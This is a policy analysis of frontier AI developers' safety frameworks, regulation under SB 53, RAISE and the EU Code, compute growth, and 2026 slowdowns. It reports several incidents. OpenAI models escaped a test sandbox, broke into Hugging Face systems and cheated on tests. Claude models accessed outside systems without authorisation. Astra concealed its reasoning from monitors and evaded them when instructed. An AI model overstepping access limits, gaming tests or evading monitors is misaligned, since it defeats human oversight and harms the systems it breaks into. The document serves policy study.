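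The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed another gap. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the platform, taking more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune (2026) that one of the models appeared to meet OpenAI's Critical standard for cybersecurity. If so, the *Preparedness Framework* required a halt, but the compliance document did not clearly require one.

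It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The law requires developers to report loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. Without an injury or a catastrophe, a developer has to report a model's misconduct only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even then, the deception is exempt if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

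### Whether safeguards may depend on competitors

SB 53 and RAISE neither permit nor forbid competitor clauses. Both laws mainly require a developer to describe its approach and then follow it, so a company could put such a clause in its compliance framework and obey the law by applying the clause as written.

Both laws do limit one version of the marginal-risk argument. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information about making a toxin if it is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. In the earlier example, where 950 people already have a rival's unguarded model, the laws would still cover the danger from a second model. The second model's developer would have to say how it manages that danger, though it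 could still say that it takes rivals into account.

The EU Code is stricter, because signatories must judge the risks "stemming from the model" itself. If a signatory defined acceptable risk partly by comparison with competitors, it would have to explain to the AI Office how a competitor's carelessness made its own model's risks acceptable, which would be difficult.

The Code allows comparisons in two narrower cases. In one, a developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than a model that anybody can download. Google reasons similarly about security, but it also considers how well competitors protect their unreleased models.

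A developer can also do less testing and reporting if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code. The developer must also know in detail how it works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A careless competitor's model would rarely qualify, so this comparison is unlikely to lower standards the way a competitor clause can.

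### What developers ask governments for

Anthropic has made the most detailed request. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why the company at first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks the evidence is now strong enough for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft, with mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse a model's release.

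Anthropic's (2026) proposal, which accompanied the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. Independent evaluators would examine their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Unlike California's fines, the proposed fines would grow with a company's global revenue.

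The proposal is more tentative about blocking models than the essay is. It lists this power as one of several "possible approaches" and says that governments could start with something lighter. If an evaluation found that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards, an agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models, or restrict those already in use, perhaps only through a court. None of these remedies would stop a company from training a more powerful model.

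The proposed test for blocking a model is close to an absolute standard, since a model could be blocked even if competing models were equally dangerous. Anthropic is therefore asking governments to impose on everyone roughly the kind of limit it stopped imposing on itself four months earlier.

OpenAI's requests changed quickly after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs added in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that a developer should have to notify any organisation whose systems its models break into. Lehane also called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's signature, two of which concerned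 independent AI assessors and auditors.

OpenAI wants Congress to build on state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's federal blueprint, published on June 2, as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the common parts of those laws into national law.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have asked for less regulation. In March 2025, Google urged the White House to support a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. Google signed the EU Code that summer, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter and said other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation.

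### What they did when lawmakers acted

California had considered a stronger law in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut it down, and to use reasonable safeguards that outside auditors would check. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked lawmakers to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

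*SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), from the same committee, called the 2025 bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Lawmakers had also removed a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed this bill, including its penalties for companies that break their own frameworks. OpenAI lobbied against it but asked for a stronger version a year later, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Lehane's statement that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 is accurate only for the later period.

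OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits badly with the competitor clause in its own framework, which lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The bill would have required reasonable safeguards from every large developer, leaving less need for such a clause, but OpenAI argued against it only eight months before adopting the clause. It said at the time that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. But in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, which would have left competitors largely free to choose their own safeguards.

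Google has a similar problem. Its case for security levels across the whole field is also a strong argument for a law. Preferring one national law to fifty state laws is consistent with that argument, but opposing the state bill when no national law was close to passing is harder to defend.

Anthropic has the clearest position on federal pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by national ones. It says Congress should override state rules on catastrophic risk only with a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. In June 2025, Amodei also publicly opposed a plan to ban state AI laws for ten years. The question remains open because, as DWT notes, President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

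Some of these positions look less flattering when compared with the companies' political spending. In federal disclosures for 2025, the last full year, Meta reported about $26 million of lobbying on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Much larger sums now go to political committees. In August 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a committee that favours light national regulation and has more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

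Brockman's donations were his own, and OpenAI can't be held responsible for every political choice its president makes. But when the company says it has supported RAISE, legislators in other states may remember what happened to the law's sponsor. Anthropic's spending matches its stated policy better, though its opponents can fairly say that it too is trying to buy influence over the rules it will have to follow.

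### Asking for a rule without following it first

A company can consistently support a law requiring care that it would not take alone, so a developer can race today and sincerely campaign for a fine on racing. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a developer that races scores two points more than if it were careful when its rival is careful, and four more when its rival races. If the government fines a developer more than four points for racing, each does better by being careful whatever the other does, and both end up with 10 points instead of 4.

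However, the fine has to be large enough. If each point is worth $10 million, the fine must exceed $40 million, but SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits may deter such a company more than the fine.

This defence also applies only to rules that would seriously disadvantage a company that followed them alone. Anthropic wants the law to require regular independent evaluation of every large developer, yet its own policy requires outside review only in certain cases. Evaluation takes staff time and reveals secrets to a few outsiders, but it wouldn't put a competitor ahead. A better excuse is that few qualified evaluators exist, which is why Anthropic's proposal gives companies six months to find one. Anthropic could still apply its proposed standard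 to its own models now and publish the result, without promising to withdraw a model that failed.

OpenAI's request for monitoring passes this test more easily, because the company later started, at considerable cost, to do what it wanted the law to require. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that when OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, it had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed. According to Lehane, by September OpenAI had expanded its monitoring during training and testing, and for Astra it checked complete records of the model's actions and reasoning.

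The defence fails altogether for a company that works against the law when legislators have a chance to pass it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said of the industry: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." A company can still oppose a badly written bill, but it should be able to name the changes that would win its support, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. Lehane now says OpenAI will back serious proposals even when they aren't what it would have written, and its response to the next state bill it dislikes will show whether that is true.

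### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to benefit themselves at the expense of competitors or the public. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established firms. New companies would have to pay for monitoring technology, safety staff and review committees that OpenAI already has. OpenAI made much the same argument against state regulation in 2025, when it warned Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

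The arithmetic partly supports Kimura. A $20 million-a-year monitoring programme would take 4 per cent of revenue at a developer with annual sales of $500 million, but 0.1 per cent at one with sales of $20 billion. If the larger company already runs such a programme, the new rule costs it nothing extra.

The usual reply is that these rules exempt small companies. SB 53 requires a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wants national rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Such exemptions answer the worry about start-ups quite well, but they don't help a mid-sized company just above the threshold, which may be the most likely to threaten the leaders.

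Thresholds based on computing power also reach smaller companies as training gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier, and asked the Commission to update it. Thresholds based on revenue can instead miss a laboratory that has billions from investors but few customers. Anthropic's proposal addresses this by also counting research spending.

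Capture is a less convincing explanation when the proposed rule would hurt the company requesting it. A power to block the most dangerous models would threaten Anthropic more than most companies, since its models are among the most capable. Anthropic might still benefit if it could influence how the rule is applied, for instance by choosing a lenient evaluator. It acknowledges this danger, which it calls "evaluator shopping", and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in important cases. It also suggests public or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they examine.

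Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, a risk that critics of new safety rules mention less often. A federal law that copied today's state requirements and barred states from going further would suit a developer that already met those requirements, and would protect it from stricter rules later. OpenAI says that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". Whether its plan would strengthen or cap regulation depends on what states could still do after Congress acted. Anthropic has committed to a much more definite answer on that point.

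## Compute and the speed of progress

Legal thresholds based on computing power go out of date as training runs grow, and developers have a similar problem in their own safety plans. They must decide how often to test their models, how much margin to leave below capability thresholds, and how early to start building the next safeguards. The right answers depend on how fast AI is improving, which most developers treat as a background trend they have to keep up with.

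### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's technical safety work. The paper focuses on AI that can match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Assumption | What it means for Google DeepMind's plan |
|---|---|
| Progress will keep coming from more computing power, more data and better algorithms | Design safeguards that fit today's way of training models |
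| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | Favour safeguards that staff can put in place quickly |
| AI that does research could make progress speed up | Hand more safety research to AI too |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly unless the inputs do | Test and correct the approach as models improve, and leave far more powerful AI for later |

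The trend behind the first assumption is steep. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s. Better algorithms have also halved the computing power needed for a given result roughly every eight months, which is equivalent to another 2.8-fold increase a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) about elevenfold a year.

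Shah and colleagues think these trends could plausibly continue until 2030. They cite Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who found that there would probably be enough electricity, chips and data by then for a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. That makes such a run technically possible, but developers would also have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which will depend largely on whether the results of each new model justify further scaling. Google is one of these developers, so its safety researchers are partly forecasting their own company's spending when they take these trends as given.

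To examine whether AI research could make progress speed up, Shah and colleagues use a growth model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. If λ is larger than β, progress is self-accelerating. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. With β = 1.2, each takes 15 per cent longer.

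The evidence doesn't show which case applies to AI. The best data come from computer chess, where the ratio of λ to β is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That suggests a slowdown but doesn't rule out acceleration. Estimates for several other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but too uncertain to be conclusive. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which makes its growth estimates too high, and assumes that nobody adds more chips, which makes them too low.

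The assumption about sudden jumps concerns progress relative to inputs, not time. If AI researchers did a year's work in a month, models could improve by a year's worth in that month without violating it. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly, and therefore want AI to speed up safety research as well. Even relative to inputs, progress is only roughly predictable. When computing power grows tenfold, forecasts of scores on broad tests can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points, which is a large error for a team trying to judge whether a model is just below a threshold.

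### Rates of progress in the frameworks

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full round of tests when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last round, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods had built up. The second rule used calendar time because the company had no good way to measure those improvements. Anthropic aimed to finish each round within about a month.

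The original 2023 policy was stricter, with a three-month testing interval and a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic lengthened the interval because staff were running frequent tests instead of better ones. It dropped the buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. But if a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic could therefore slow its training as well as speed up its work on safeguards.

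Anthropic's current policy relies more on a regular schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

Google uses alert thresholds to warn that a model could reach a dangerous capability before the next full assessment. The safety buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous capability has to cover any progress made before that assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer, but it leaves the size of the buffer to its own judgment.

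### What faster progress does to a safety margin

In an example from Anthropic, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the rate of progress doubles, two years of growth fit into one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

When effective compute grows g-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes

ln 4 / ln g years.

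That is about 7.6 months at the normal rate and 3.8 months at the doubled rate. The same method shows what happens to other parts of a safety plan:

| | Ninefold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Growth during one month of testing | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Growth during six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Time before a sixfold buffer runs out | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
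| Growth during nine months of work on a safeguard | 5.2-fold | 27-fold |

If developers must test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, they automatically test twice as often when the rate of progress doubles. Tests scheduled by the calendar don't adjust this way, so the safety buffer has to cover more progress between them. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would easily cover a six-month gap at the normal rate, but at double that rate it would run out more than a month before the next test. To cover the same period after the rate doubles, a company has to square its buffer, so a threefold buffer would have to become ninefold.

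Safeguards are harder to speed up than tests. If a new safeguard takes nine months to build, staff must normally start when the model's effective compute is still about a fifth of the threshold. At the doubled rate, they would have to either start at 1/27 of the threshold, when tests might show hardly any sign of the danger, or finish the safeguard in four and a half months.

Effective compute is a less exact guide to danger than these figures make it seem, since one ability may appear after a twofold increase and another not even after a tenfold one. This uncertainty is a reason for a larger buffer. Shah and colleagues make the same point about unpredictable progress, but warn that protecting against every possible surprise would eventually take too many resources.

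### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic also uses the rate of progress as a capability threshold. In 2024, it estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. It got this figure by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from algorithms and, by an informal estimate, 3-fold from improvements made after the main training run. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of such growth in one year, roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

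The July 2026 version has no fixed number. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the second condition, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible, and that progress will therefore accelerate further.

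Under Anthropic's definition of the normal rate, the new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without such help. A gradual speed-up caused by AI therefore can't raise the standard for later models. But AI now does so much of the work that nobody can directly observe how fast Anthropic would progress without it.

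The threshold excludes faster progress that comes from buying more chips. If Anthropic's computing power began to grow 27-fold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow 81-fold. The company would not have crossed the threshold, but its safety margins would shrink exactly as they do in the table.

Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold isn't met if AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI found enough improvements to keep it at ninefold. AI would have doubled what the rate of progress would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might continue without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway progress. That is sensible for this purpose, but the company would still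 depend on AI for half its progress, which would give the AI plenty of opportunity for sabotage. A separate threshold covers that danger.

Other developers use different rates. OpenAI's Critical threshold, at five times the pace of 2024, requires much more acceleration than Anthropic's doubling. Google has a threshold for AI that accelerates progress "substantially" from historical rates, but it doesn't specify by how much. Two companies with the same rate of progress could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they had entered a dangerous period.

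### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from the companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every seven as before. This rate is 1.75 times the earlier one, close to the twofold increase in Anthropic's threshold. But task length is only one measure of capability, and the figure doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

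Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

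Even a large gain in coding speed can have a modest effect on research. If coding takes half the time in a project and becomes eight times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would go twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

AI would speed up research much more if it could also choose what to work on, but the evidence that it can is mixed. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments when a colleague had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude models for a better next step. A Claude judge that was shown how each session ended rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it rated the models'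 suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output", but the figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power.

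Outsiders have reason to be cautious about these numbers, since AI companies benefit from showing how useful their products are. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Still, both companies published the weaknesses of their measures along with the results. The evidence supports the claim that parts of AI research have sped up, but not that AI progress has become three or eight times faster.

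### What one developer can change

A developer controls how large its training runs are, when they start and how much research it hands to AI. OpenAI cannot treat automated research as entirely outside its control, because it set itself the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It says it has met that goal, and it plans to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

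But restricting one activity may do little to slow a company overall. On August 7, shortly after a pause in some of its training, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent. Use by other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of that drop, which implies that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction still kept the most dangerous model in a safer place.

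If one developer stops buying chips while they are scarce, its competitors will probably buy its share, and the total amount of training will hardly fall. The effect could be larger over several years, because manufacturers build factories and power companies build plants partly in response to expected orders. A developer can influence those expectations, but only governments or many buyers together can cap the total amount of training.

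Spending commitments make the trend harder to reverse. According to Shah and colleagues, the cost of training frontier models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and investments on this scale require plans that are expensive to change. If a developer has agreed to pay $20 billion a year for computing power, leaving half of it unused for three months would waste $2.5 billion, so its leaders would have a strong reason to find another use for it. After signing such a contract, they may see rapid growth as a fact they must adapt to, although they helped to create it. Anthropic's large deals for computing power raise this problem even though its leaders want the industry to slow down.

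### Would the trend continue anyway?

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, because it would mainly change which company leads. A hypothetical calculation can support this. Suppose five developers contribute equally to ninefold annual growth and one of them stops. If nobody replaces its contribution and the rate of progress falls by a fifth, a fourfold increase takes 9.5 months instead of 7.6. If the other four make up 85 per cent of the loss, as other models did inside OpenAI, it takes 7.8 months, a delay of about a week.

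That is probably too pessimistic about a lone pause, since a manager can move chips between teams much faster than competitors can replace a whole company's staff, data and ideas. It also leaves out any competitors that slow down in response. But even if the larger estimate of two months is right, a company would achieve little by giving up its place at the frontier.

Each company may be right that it can't change the trend much alone, but the trend consists of such companies' choices, so together they could change it. There are few frontier developers, and each is responsible for a substantial share of the growth that all of them cite as a reason to hurry. If all five in the example held the computing power of their training runs constant, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, from better algorithms, and a fourfold increase would take 15 months. It would probably take longer,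 because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

Anthropic accepts most of this reply. It says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its own successors without human help, is "not inevitable", and that the future depends partly on what people choose to do if current trends continue. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had. Anthropic therefore treats the industry's speed as changeable but makes its own slowdown conditional.

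OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that confidence in safety has to constrain the growth of AI systems, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. But he also said the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to powerful AI.

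Whether the argument is circular depends on how a company uses its models. Faster research could improve safety if enough of it went into defences and those defences were ready before the new dangers arrived. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. If AI later helps capability research more, they say, developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety.

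A developer can decide how to divide that effort without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such reports would be more useful if they included the share of agents' work and computing power that went to safety research, because readers could then see whether a company moving fast in order to build defences was building them.

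## When a developer slowed down alone

Developers who argue that slowing down alone achieves little usually rely on predictions of what their competitors would do. Events in 2026 offer some evidence to compare with those predictions. Anthropic kept a powerful model from the public in the spring, and OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced training in the summer, both without waiting for a competitor to agree.

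### What OpenAI held back

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls on their internet access and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An internal research model did most of this, largely to find answers to the test. One team had noticed warning signs in late May, but OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until July 20. It then locked away the research model's files, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had since deactivated the model.

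| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Just after the incident | Stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one |
| Following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Announced that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
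| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow |

If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI traced the breach, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Smaller training runs and work on products continued throughout. OpenAI told its newsletter readers that the hold was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

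The new monitoring is probably the most lasting burden. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors now check all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

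OpenAI estimates that its monitors need roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use they monitor. If a company spent 30 per cent of its computing power on monitored use, the monitors would add 6 per cent to its total. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. That is tiny compared with the $750 billion or so that OpenAI reportedly plans to spend on computing through 2030, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*.

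### What the framework required

The *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap in 2025, and OpenAI filled it while Astra was already in development.

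On August 7, OpenAI listed new controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. If the new controls count as a specified standard, the framework allowed OpenAI to continue the rest. If they don't, the framework, read strictly, required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra as soon as it considered Astra Critical.

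Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI thought the slowdown broadly fitted the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. But OpenAI wrote the new requirements, applied them and judged the result in under four weeks, so outsiders could not know beforehand what would count as a pass.

In other respects OpenAI did more than the framework required. The two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release, whether or not they were Critical. The new monitoring applies to models at Sol's level, which OpenAI rates only High. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it named the breach as one of two reasons for slowing down.

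### What OpenAI did with the time

eWeek reported that Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that "pacing buys time, not safety". The safety results for Astra were mostly encouraging. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In simulations based on the July breach, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

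OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported one result that got worse from Sol to Astra. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the expensive new monitoring partly relies on, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol when nobody had told it to evade monitoring.

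### Whether OpenAI fell behind

Some outside experts expected the slowdown to hurt OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, thought OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals didn't.

Anthropic looked ready to take advantage of OpenAI's pause. In mid-August, days before OpenAI disclosed the pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It then made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on September 1 (mythos.one, *How to Use Claude Mythos*), two days before Astra's release.

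Even so, Patience (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Astra beat Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published. Latent Space (2026), a publication for AI engineers, wrote that OpenAI had "turned the tables" for the first time in its rivalry with Anthropic. OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish, but the results suggest that it had not lost its place.

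However, they are a poor measure of the harm done by the longest hold. The large run that OpenAI delayed was for future versions of Astra, so any damage would appear in later models. We also can't tell how late Astra itself was, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. It came out 27 days after the August 7 finding, but the company would have needed some of that time for ordinary tests.

Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, that it had also slowed down, pausing higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, partly because internet access had mistakenly been left open in one testing environment. Anthropic had resumed most of the training by the time of the announcement. Its earlier statement that it needed no pause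 could still be accurate, since it stopped only some kinds of training.

The two companies' slowdowns probably overlapped, although Anthropic didn't disclose its own until the end of August. OpenAI therefore took the risk of slowing down alone, but its closest competitor wasn't training at full speed. This is good evidence that a developer can slow down without a promise from its rivals, but weaker evidence of what happens when those rivals don't slow down.

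Slowing down may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. That is an outsider's guess, but it is consistent with Amodei's view that careful companies attract people more easily.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was its decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, which it announced on April 7, 2026, in the model's *System Card* (2026). Mythos Preview was the company's most capable model so far and could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

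Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the first partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic was not bound by any promise to do this. It noted in the system card that the decision did not come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had removed the promise to pause from that policy six weeks earlier.

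On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class. It shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5 but passes risky requests to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on all benchmarks, and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models. By Anthropic's own measurements, no rival had overtaken it in those nine weeks. OpenAI had also restricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, since R&D World's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* reported that Anthropic was valued at nearly a trillion dollars that June.

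A developer gives up much less by withholding a model from the public than by not training it. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, and it could help with their research while the public had no access to it. If a withheld model speeds up its developer's work, the developer's lead may even grow.

A quieter slowdown that began in April affected Anthropic's development more directly. The company was creating training environments (the tasks models practise on during reinforcement learning) faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, and the company still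 released Fable 5 in June.

### A delay for commercial reasons

Google DeepMind's best-known delay of 2026 gives some idea of how a late release can hurt a developer, though the delay was unrelated to safety. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but held it back to improve its coding. Outlook Business' *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Over Coding Issues* reported that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 3 per cent after the news and that engineers feared losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. By August the model had missed three deadlines, according to Fortune (2026).

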